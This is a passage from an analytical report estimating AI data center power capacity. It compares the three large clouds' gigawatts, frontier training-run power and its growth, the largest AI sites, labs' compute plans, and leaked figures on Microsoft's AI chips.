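Over the four years, the companies spent $1.2 trillion, enough to build 38 GW of AI data centers or 57 GW of ordinary ones. That would cover the estimated 33 GW they added.

The close match with the AI column from 2023 to 2025 is partly luck, because many of the new halls hold ordinary servers. Some of the money went to Amazon's other businesses and to sites that hadn't opened yet, and all three companies had to replace old servers. If servers last about six years, the companies replaced half of those in their 16 GW of older halls during the three years, for roughly $80 billion. Leasing, by contrast, lowers capital spending per gigawatt, because the landlord pays for the building and the rent may not count as capital spending.

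Spending is harder to reconcile with the low estimate of 26 GW. If 54% of that total was also added between 2023 and 2025, the companies added 14 GW for $616 billion, or $44 billion per gigawatt. That is more than Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a campus full of AI chips, even though the companies leased many of the buildings. The same calculation for the high estimate of 46 GW gives $25 billion per gigawatt, which is reasonable for a mixture of AI sites and ordinary data centers. This check makes 26 GW unlikely but doesn't help choose between 35 GW and 46 GW.

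The 2026 budget could buy noticeably more than the 14 GW the companies seem likely to add that year. Advance payments for sites opening in 2027 probably explain much of the difference, and higher memory prices also reduce how much capacity each dollar buys.

### Two decades of cloud building beside AI's plans

The closest published comparison covers the whole industry, not just the three clouds. Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the world will add more than 50 GW of data centers in 2027, which they say is about as much as the industry had accumulated through 2024.

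Their historical figure of 50 GW is plausible only as IT power. The International Energy Agency's estimate for 2024 implies that the world's data centers drew an average of 47 GW, including cooling. If the 50 GW were facility power, those data centers would have been running at 95% of capacity. Patel and colleagues' similar estimate, 49 GW for 2023, is explicitly for IT power. The three clouds' 25 GW of facility power at the end of 2024 supplied about 21 GW of IT power, which would have been roughly two-fifths of the world total.

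By the end of 2025 the three clouds had about 29 GW of IT power. If the 2027 forecast uses the same unit, the world would add 1.7 times that much in one year. The investor Brad Gerstner thought an earlier version of the forecast, 43 GW, was too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW. Even 25 GW would equal 86% of what the three clouds had accumulated in two decades. To support their higher number, Ontiveros and colleagues point to more than 24 GW at just 40 campuses, all in advanced construction and due in 2027. Both forecasts include data centers for ordinary computing.

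Plans specifically for AI are also large next to the 35 GW of facility power:

- The International Energy Agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, according to Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. That is about 1.4 times the three clouds' total.
- Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario has 183 GW of US projects finished by 2032, about five times the total.
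- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, an ambition that Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* examines. At that pace, matching the three clouds would take about eight months.

Some of this future capacity will belong to the three clouds. Cleanview counts 44 GW under development for Amazon alone, about three times what AWS had at the end of 2025.

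## How much power frontier AI training takes

AI companies quote power figures for single training runs, for individual sites and for all the computing used by a lab, meaning a company or division that develops frontier models, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At the end of 2025, the largest training run probably needed 200 to 300 MW, the largest AI site had over 600 MW of IT power, and all of OpenAI's computing had 1.9 GW. The largest run's power was therefore probably equal to less than 1% of the three clouds' 35 GW, and OpenAI's total was equal to about 5%.

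### The power of one training run

The power a training run needs depends on the number of chips and the power each one uses, including overheads. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, reports that xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100s at its Colossus site in Memphis. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the server power per H100 at 1,275 W.

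| What the figure covers | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips alone | 100,000 × 700 W | 70 MW |
| Servers | 100,000 × 1,275 W | 128 MW |
| IT power | Servers × 1.14 for network and other equipment | 145 MW |
| Facility power | IT power × a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 | 174–203 MW |

EPRI estimates the cluster's peak capacity at around 150 MW, including cooling. This is lower than the result in the table, perhaps because the servers never all draw their rated maximum at once. The run probably needed 150 to 200 MW.

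OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained on a cluster that drew 22 MW, so the record power draw for training grew about sevenfold in two years. DeepSeek-V3 needed only around 3 MW, and it matched Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training computation.

### The trend and the forecast for 2030

Over 15 years, the power needed to train the ten largest models of their time grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, EPRI estimates. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, has grown faster, at about fourfold a year since 2018. Power grew more slowly because chips became more efficient and developers let their runs last longer. Total computation is power multiplied by energy efficiency and time, so the yearly growth factors combine like this:

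growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

If compute grows fourfold while efficiency grows by 40% and duration by 26%, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or 2.27. The forecast for 2030 uses the same formula with different inputs.

| Yearly growth factor | Recent trend | Forecast to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.26–1.4 | 1.33–1.52 |
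| Duration of a run | 1.26–1.5 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Power | 2.2 | 2.2–2.9 |

The largest training run is forecast to draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, up from about 100 MW in early 2025. All US data centers together drew about 20 GW on average in 2023. The white paper doesn't model in detail whether utilities could supply that much power, and it calls the higher growth rates less likely to be achievable.

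Power grows faster in the forecast than it has in the past, mainly because training runs can't keep getting longer at the same rate. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days to train, and Grok 3 may have taken 120. Earlier research cited by EPRI found that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a rival could start later with better hardware and algorithms, finish at the same time and get a better model. To keep quadrupling compute each year within that limit, developers would have to use more chips. If they accept slower growth in compute instead, the lower end of the forecast is more likely.

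The highest efficiency figure, 1.52, assumes that developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which could double the computation per watt. Epoch AI now believes that most frontier runs already use 8-bit arithmetic. If developers get the full benefit, the formula gives power growth of about 2.4 times a year, not 2.75. But they might use the gain to do more computation rather than to save power.

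Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's GB200 servers would need about 2.1 GW of IT power to provide that much compute, slightly more than the white paper's range for 2028, though newer chips would need less.

The forecast is hard to check against recent models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. If the largest runs have grown at the forecast rates, they will need about 450 to 750 MW of facility power at the end of 2026.

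### The largest AI sites

Any of the three largest AI sites has enough power for a run of that size. The table gives estimates of their IT power in November 2026, from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the second column gives the resulting range for each site.

| Site | IT power | Range within a factor of 1.4 | Planned IT power |
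|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 741–1,452 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 676–1,324 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 589–1,154 MW | 824 MW, already reached |

The ranges overlap so much that the true order could be different. The order also depends on the measure. Abilene has more computing power than New Carlisle, at 1.02 million H100-equivalents compared with 818,000, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's latest chips. Colossus 2 may have the highest facility power. At Epoch AI's usual PUEs of 1.4 for Colossus 2 and 1.2 for New Carlisle, the sites can draw 1.32 GW and 1.24 GW respectively.

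The largest planned site in the ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power expected in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI includes planned sites only if construction has started and they have a significant chance of being finished, so the ranking leaves out some much larger announcements. OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy in August 2026 (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That campus is more than four times the size of the Wisconsin site.

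### How Epoch AI measures a site

When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it uses the same method as the Grok calculation above. In 2025 OpenAI planned to put 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Abilene. At 1,833 W of server power per chip and the usual factor of 1.14, the chips need 836 MW of IT power, or 1.17 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. OpenAI announced a plan for 1.2 GW.

Companies often keep chip counts secret, so analysts also estimate power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. This works because almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and fans, and measures the fans. It then estimates cooling capacity using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Some of the heat comes from power supplies and lighting, so Epoch AI divides the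 capacity by a factor that accounts for them to get IT power.

For one building at Google's data center in Omaha, the model's estimate closely matches one based on a permit. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 211.7 MW.

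Omaha is one of only two cases in which Epoch AI could compare the model with the true cooling capacity, and the model was nearly exact in both. At sites with other power estimates, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of those estimates. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data. Product specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two, since the same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how fast its fans run.

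Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. The analysts first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also doesn't cover standard AWS buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. The estimate for New Carlisle, the largest site in the ranking, therefore probably depends more on permits, company statements and chip numbers.

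Permits list backup generators and sometimes gas turbines, but the plans can change, and the generators may cover only part of the load, as at Fairwater Atlanta. The best estimates combine several kinds of evidence. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six values for each building's facility power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

The date of an estimate matters as much as the method. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) shows Abilene's IT power rising from 421 to 618 MW on October 28, because the data were revised, and to 824 MW on November 1, because construction had progressed. A week later, the October 27 figure would have been too low by almost half.

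It is also hard to tell when a site started operating. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then.

Forecasts of opening dates have been somewhat optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW of facility power in January 2026 and Abilene to do so in July. According to Epoch's later data, New Carlisle seems to have passed 1 GW in March and Abilene around the start of November. Epoch also expected Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, now called Fairwater Atlanta, to reach about 1 GW in March. That site has 636 MW of IT power and is still below 1 GW of facility power.

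### The record for one site

The record for computing power at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. It rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta held the record for some of the time between. The trend is based on only ten record-setting points, each an estimate. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to reflect possible errors in those estimates, 90% of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year.

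Electrical power has grown more slowly. Colossus needed about 145 MW of IT power for its first 100,000 chips, and New Carlisle had 1,037 MW about 26 months later. That is roughly 2.5-fold growth a year, or a doubling every nine months, which is close to the middle of the forecast for training runs.

Epoch AI expects the record to stall until the second half of 2027, with no site much larger than Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It then expects the record to return to the trend when QTS's site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana open. But it has since cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Hyperion's projected 3.7 million at the start of 2028 is also below the 5.3 million that 3.3-fold growth would give by then, though within the margin of error.

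### Why a site and a training run differ

A site's capacity is only an upper limit on the power a training run can use there. The owner can divide the chips among several customers or jobs. For example, Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic. The network between buildings may also be too slow for them to work as one machine.

Companies may also build more capacity than one training run needs to keep their options open. Amazon's Indiana campus could reportedly support a single massive run when complete, but EPRI notes that Amazon may use it to train smaller models or answer users' requests if such large runs prove unnecessary. The chips are too expensive to leave idle between runs, so a site's power demand continues after training ends.

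A training run can also be too large for any one site. In a common arrangement, each site has a copy of the model and processes different data. The sites then exchange and combine the changes they have calculated, and update every copy so that the copies stay identical. They repeat this at every step, and chips can sit idle while waiting for data from the other sites.

Google trained Gemini 1.5 across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and it has reportedly built clusters whose parts are 15 to 50 miles apart. EPRI finds that network delays are short enough, in principle, to connect sites thousands of miles apart. However, greater distances make training less efficient and require a lot of new optical fiber. According to Epoch AI, clusters that span several campuses are uncommon today and have been demonstrated only below frontier scale.

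Developers may be able to keep their largest training runs at a single site for a few more years. A run of 1 to 2 GW in 2028 would fit at Fairwater Wisconsin, which could draw about 2.7 GW at a PUE of 1.2. A 4 GW run in 2030 would need more power than any site in Epoch AI's ranking can supply, so the developer would have to use several sites or finish a much larger campus, such as the 10 GW one OpenAI has leased. Splitting the run would make it easier to find enough electricity at each site, but the run would still need the same number of chips and at least as much total power.

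### How much power whole labs use

OpenAI has disclosed computing capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers it about 90% likely that these figures refer to IT power. If so, the 1.9 GW implies 1.74 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.64 million estimated from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If it were facility power, OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million. The disclosed figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, which could raise the totals by up to about 25%.

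The usual figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, is less reliable because it comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. (Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* attributes the figure to Anthropic.) Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but according to the memo, it had 74% as much power. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

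The other large labs belong to companies that also use AI chips for other purposes. Epoch AI estimates their computing power in H100-equivalents. The table converts these estimates to IT power using Epoch's figures of 945 to 977 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the Nvidia chips and TPUs then in use.

| Lab | IT power at the end of 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | Its own disclosure |
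| Google DeepMind | 1.6 GW (1.0–2.6) | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW (1.0–1.9) | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.1 GW (0.6–1.7) | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6–0.7 GW | Known sites, plus smaller ones |

The figures for Google and Meta are the weakest, because each is based on the assumption that the lab gets about half of its parent company's AI computing power.

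A lab's largest training run uses only a small part of its power. In 2025, OpenAI spent about half of its computing budget on research and development, including many experiments and smaller models, and most of the rest on serving users. Epoch AI estimated that year that training, experiments and serving users each took roughly a third of AI power across the industry. If OpenAI's largest run at the end of 2025 was on trend, it used around a tenth of the company's capacity.

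### Labs' plans for 2026 and 2027

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year. But in its amended prospectus of November 2, Anthropic said it expected to have more than 3.5 GW by the end of 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027, according to *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026), an AI-generated brief on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

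| Lab | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | 5–6 GW (outside forecasts) | "low double-digit" GW (OpenAI's forecast) |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW | over 3.5 GW (prospectus) | over 7 GW (prospectus), 7–8 GW (OpenAI's memo) |

The prospectus is a better guide than the outside forecasts, even when reported second-hand, because a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to be careful. However, its figure is only a minimum, and the brief doesn't specify whether it refers to IT or facility power. If the forecasts were too high for Anthropic, they may also have been too high for OpenAI.

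Anthropic's contracts make its goal for 2027 believable. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Anthropic should therefore already have arranged much of what it will use at the end of 2027. In the first half of 2026, the value of its leases signed but not yet started rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion. The prospectus describes a "compute-constrained environment" in which customers want more than Anthropic can supply.

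A lab can grow partly by renting existing data centers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceXAI, which had previously used the site itself. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX give it access to as much as $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Anthropic gets most of its other capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so adding its gigawatts to theirs would count many of the same chips twice. It has also begun leasing chips directly and placing them in data centers that partners run for it.

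OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is vague about both the amount and the date. Epoch AI uses 12 GW at the end of 2027 as an example. To reach that, OpenAI's capacity would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, after tripling in each of the previous two years. Blockport reports that OpenAI told investors it would reach this level within 12 months and 30 GW by 2030. Going from 12 GW at the end of 2027 to 30 GW at the end of 2030 would require growth of only about 36% a year.

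OpenAI may lower its expectations for 2027. It was discussing a revision after candidates who favor restricting data centers won seats in the November 2026 US elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

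## How much of the clouds' capacity runs AI chips

About a third of the three clouds' capacity, roughly 12 of 35 GW, ran AI chips at the end of 2025. Most of the rest was for ordinary computing, such as websites, databases and email. None of the companies publishes this split, so the estimate starts from the number of AI chips manufacturers have sold. For Microsoft, two leaks provide a check, but they are hard to reconcile with each other.

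### From chips sold to gigawatts

Chip makers report their revenue to investors, which lets analysts estimate how much power the world's AI chips need without finding the data centers that hold them. Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sold in each quarter. It multiplies each number by the chip's thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most power the chip can draw for a sustained period. It then multiplies by an overhead factor that covers servers, networking, cooling and power distribution:

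facility power = chips sold × TDP × overhead factor

With a factor of 2.5, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, nearly as much as New York State uses at its peak. The count includes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them.

Dividing the 30 GW by 2.5 leaves 12 GW for the chips alone. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI hardware needed over 10 GW. That estimate seems to leave out the overhead, which helps explain why it is much lower than 30 GW. It also covered 15 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 20 million in Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025.

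Epoch AI derived the factor of 2.5 from a data center full of GB200 servers, which hold Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But its guide to the chip ownership data puts a data center's total power at roughly twice the chips' TDP, which would lower the world total from 30 to 24 GW. Both factors are reasonable. The table shows the factor calculated from the server, network and PUE figures in earlier sections.

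| Chips and building | Overhead factor | Total for 12 GW of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, PUE of 1.2 | 2.1 | 25 GW |
| Blackwell, PUE of 1.4 | 2.4 | 29 GW |
| H100, PUE of 1.2 | 2.5 | 30 GW |
| H100, PUE of 1.4 | 2.9 | 35 GW |

The three clouds run efficient buildings with chips of both generations, so a factor between 2 and 2.5 suits them best.

These totals are the power the chips would draw if they all ran at full power at the same time, so they can be compared with installed capacity but overstate average use. Epoch AI extrapolated some sales for the last quarter of 2025 and left out small manufacturers such as Groq and Cerebras.

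A larger problem is that many of the chips sold by the end of 2025 weren't running yet. Epoch AI counts a chip when the seller records the revenue, which can happen when Nvidia delivers it to a company that assembles servers. The cloud company still has to receive and install the server. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the whole delay is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two.

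Reducing the 30 GW in proportion gives 24 GW for a delay of one quarter and 18 GW for a delay of two. The true reduction is probably smaller, because the chips not yet running are the newest, which do more computing per watt.

### Each cloud's share

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google first, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the world total. Google's own TPUs provide almost 4 million of these. An article reposted by longform.social gives Epoch AI's figures for the others: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

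The table converts the three clouds' shares into facility power by applying them to the world totals of 24 and 30 GW.

| Owner | H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | Share of world total | Facility power, factor of 2 | Facility power, factor of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 6.0 GW | 7.5 GW |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 4.2 GW | 5.3 GW |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 3.0 GW | 3.8 GW |
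| **Three clouds** | **11 million** | **55%** | **13 GW** | **17 GW** |

If a fifth of these chips were not yet running, the three clouds' working AI chips needed 10.6 to 13.2 GW, or 30–38% of their 35 GW of capacity. By the same method, AI chips took up 51–64% of Google's capacity, 34–42% of Microsoft's and 15–19% of Amazon's.

Google's electricity use suggests that its true figure is near the bottom of its range. Its data centers drew about 2.4 GW on average in 2022 and about 5.6 GW by the end of 2025. If AI chips caused the entire increase and ran at a 70% load factor, they needed about 4.6 GW of capacity, slightly less than the 4.8 GW that the chip data give at a factor of 2. The 4.6 GW estimate leaves out the TPUs Google already had before 2022, but it probably also includes some growth in Google's ordinary services.

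For Amazon, the higher figure is more likely. The table uses the same computing per watt for every company's chips, but Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than most. About 500,000 of Amazon's 2.5 million H100-equivalents came from Trainium2 chips at the New Carlisle campus. If all of Amazon's chips were as inefficient as those, they would need 3.8 GW.

The estimates for Microsoft depend more on judgment. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, but not how much each buys. Epoch AI divides the revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against their capital spending. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft designs itself, but notes that Microsoft has produced far fewer of its own chips than Google or Amazon.

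### Two leaks about Microsoft's AI chips

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that only about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW served AI chips. That is less than half the capacity that the ownership data imply for nine months earlier. Microsoft has not confirmed Bloomberg's figures (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Targets 38-Gigawatt Data Center Network By 2032*).

According to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026), the Guardian reported another leak on August 17, 2026, in which internal documents showed that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI accelerators installed in the middle of the year. ServerNews adds that fewer than half a million of them were Blackwell chips, although Nvidia's public statements suggested Microsoft should have about a million.

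If 500,000 of the accelerators are Blackwells (with a TDP of 1,200 W) and the other 1.7 million are H100s (700 W), the chips alone need 1.8 GW. The rest of the servers and the network equipment raise this to 3.5 GW of IT power, and a PUE of 1.2 brings it to 4.2 GW of facility power. The true figure is probably a little lower because Microsoft still has many A100s, which use less power than H100s.

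The next table applies the same ratios to the other sources. Bloomberg's figure appears twice because the reports don't specify which kind of power it measures.

| Source | Date | Chips alone | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's share of chips sold | End of 2025 | 2.1 GW | 4.1 GW | 5.0 GW |
| The Guardian's count of installed chips | Mid-2026 | 1.8 GW | 3.5 GW | 4.2 GW |
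| Bloomberg, if the 2 GW covers chips alone | September 2026 | 2.0 GW | 3.9 GW | 4.7 GW |
| Bloomberg, if the 2 GW is facility power | September 2026 | 0.8 GW | 1.7 GW | 2.0 GW |

The three sources agree well if Bloomberg's 2 GW covers the chips alone. Two older figures also fit this reading. Microsoft reportedly planned to have 1.8 million accelerators by the end of 2024, and ServerNews cites evidence that Microsoft's AI capacity that year was 1.23 GW. That works out to 683 W per accelerator, close to the TDP of an H100, so Microsoft's internal figures for AI capacity may leave out the overhead.

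But that isn't the natural way to read "2 of 12 GW", and it is hard to square with Microsoft's plans. 李 reports that Microsoft expects AI to take up about a third of its 38 GW in 2032, or 12.7 GW. If that figure also covered only the chips, they would need about 30 GW of facility power, leaving 8 GW for ordinary computing. That is barely more than today, even though Microsoft is building a large new group of data centers near Atlanta mainly for ordinary computing.

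If the 2 GW is facility power, however, the chip count is hard to explain. Besides 500,000 Blackwells, it includes 1.7 million accelerators that would have to average about 150 W each, less than half the TDP of an A100. The count might include many small chips, or machines in neocloud data centers that Bloomberg's total leaves out. Microsoft's AI capacity was therefore between 2 and 5 GW, and both chip counts fit the upper half of that range better. If it was only 2 GW at the end of 2025, the three clouds' AI total would be about 10 GW instead of 12.

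### Whether Microsoft is missing chips

The Guardian used leaked documents to argue that Microsoft had far fewer accelerators than its stated capacity would suggest. It divided Microsoft's capacity by the power each accelerator needs, following a method proposed by academics. According to ServerNews, 10 GW of AI data centers should hold about 6.4 million accelerators, or one per 1.56 kilowatts. If Microsoft had instead started with 1.23 GW of AI capacity in 2024 and added 5 GW, it should have about 4 million, nearly twice the number in the documents.

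Both calculations assume that all the capacity is for AI. At 1.56 kilowatts each, 2.2 million accelerators need 3.4 GW, which is well within Microsoft's 12 GW. Ordinary servers can account for the rest, so the chip count doesn't show that any data centers are missing or empty.

Microsoft said the Guardian's estimates were inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions, but didn't explain which ones. A representative pointed out that the company uses many kinds of chips, including its own and those of Nvidia, AMD and Intel. That makes a calculation based on H100s less precise, but only a very different mix of chips would close a gap of nearly two to one.

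The investigation's evidence on Microsoft's spending is harder to dismiss. Microsoft has spent about $280 billion on land, buildings and computing equipment since 2022, and it says most of its recent capital spending goes to AI. At $32 billion per gigawatt, half of that sum would pay for 4.4 GW of AI sites, and 80% would pay for 7 GW. Some of the money went to sites not yet open and to chips waiting for a building with power, but 2 GW of AI capacity would still be low for that much spending.

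Sources inside Microsoft also told the Guardian that the company's number of AI chips had barely changed over the past year. That is hard to reconcile with Fairwater Atlanta, which opened in stages between October 2025 and June 2026. The site would hold about 300,000 chips if Blackwell servers used all of its 636 MW of IT power. Microsoft may have retired a similar number of old chips, or, as ServerNews suggests, the documents may leave out some sites used by OpenAI.

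Microsoft also uses AI chips that none of these counts include in its total, because neoclouds own them. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave* describes an agreement with Nebius for about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each chip needs as much power as the similar GB200, they would require roughly 0.3 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4.

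The AI share of Microsoft's own capacity should rise quickly. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company plans to make its own Maia chips the main hardware for running AI across its products from 2027, and expects them to draw several gigawatts. Yet if all the figures in the 2032 plan measure facility power, Microsoft will add about 11 GW for AI and 15 GW for ordinary computing. Alistair Speirs, an executive in its cloud infrastructure business, told Bloomberg that new AI tools increasingly need ordinary processors as well as GPUs. For example, an AI agent that searches a database or tests a program does much of that work on ordinary servers.

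### Why an ordinary hall can't simply switch to AI

If the three clouds' ordinary data halls could easily take AI chips, they would be a reserve of more than 20 GW with power already connected. The main technical obstacle is the gap in power per rack described earlier.

An older hall with 10 megawatts of IT power might hold 1,000 racks that use 10 kilowatts each. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs about 132 kilowatts, so 76 of these racks would use all the power in the hall. The owner would have to deliver 13 times as much power to each of those 76 positions and install pipes for liquid cooling. The other 924 positions would be empty.

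Older AI chips fit more easily. A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts, so the same hall could run one in each rack with air cooling, for a total of 8,000 H100s. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft to double new data center capacity this year* reports, citing a leaked document, that Microsoft had AI clusters in 98 places by early 2024, after adding 39 in six months. If these clusters shared the 1.23 GW of AI capacity reported for 2024, they averaged about 13 MW each.

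On Microsoft's July 2025 earnings call, Nadella told investors that all of the company's regions could support liquid cooling. But a region is a group of data centers, so the claim could be true even if only the newest buildings in each region have it. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes liquid cooling at the chip as a feature of Microsoft's new designs, which suggests that most older halls would still need a refit.

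The network matters most for training, because chips working on the same model exchange data constantly and so are placed close together. Microsoft gave its Fairwater buildings two storeys to shorten the cables between hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to Data Centre Magazine. In a converted hall with one server per rack, the same number of chips would need far more floor space and longer cables. This is less of a problem for inference, because a small group of chips can answer a request on its own.

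Microsoft's early training clusters fit inside an ordinary campus. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the first large one, in Iowa, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and had about 25,000 A100s in part of one building. At 400 W each, those chips needed only 10 MW before overheads. The largest training runs now need 10 to 20 times as much power, more than most single buildings can supply.

Cloud regions are also in the wrong places for very large training clusters, which need a great deal of power in one place but can be far from any customer. Azure's regions let customers keep data in a particular country and close to their users, and many are split into *availability zones*, separate sites with independent power, cooling and networking, as Baxtel describes. This protects customers from local failures but divides a region's capacity into smaller pieces.

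Microsoft's planned campus in Pecos, Texas, shows how much the ideal site for AI differs from a regional cloud site. eWeek reports that the campus should add about 2 GW and will initially run on a natural-gas plant next door, without a grid connection. Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI* (2026) says on-site power lets the company open capacity as fast as customers need it. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Builds for Two Worlds* describes such AI campuses as a new class of infrastructure that Microsoft is expanding alongside its regional clouds.

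Even a hall with suitable power, cooling and location usually contains servers running customers' databases and websites. The cloud company would have to move or shut down those servers to convert the hall, and Microsoft is already short of ordinary capacity in some regions. At a load factor of 50–70%, much of the unused power comes from equipment drawing less than its maximum and from a safety margin for busy periods, rather than from empty halls. Conversion makes the most sense when old servers are due for replacement, but the company then has to find room for their work elsewhere.

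### Who uses the AI chips

The three clouds rent out many of their AI chips and keep the rest for their own research and products. Epoch AI considers it unclear which use is largest. Google, which has disclosed more than the others, expected about half of its AI computing power to go to its cloud business in 2025 and just over half in 2026. That share includes Google's Gemini models when businesses use them through the cloud.

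The top five AI labs probably used under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 10–15% of the AI computing power in operation. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had 20–30%, or fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents. The AI labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%, if each had about half of its parent company's chips. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting the chips they use for this could raise the five labs' share by up to 5 percentage points.

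The range is wide mainly because the world total is uncertain. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would be 14% of that total if 12 million were running worldwide, and 11% if 16 million were.

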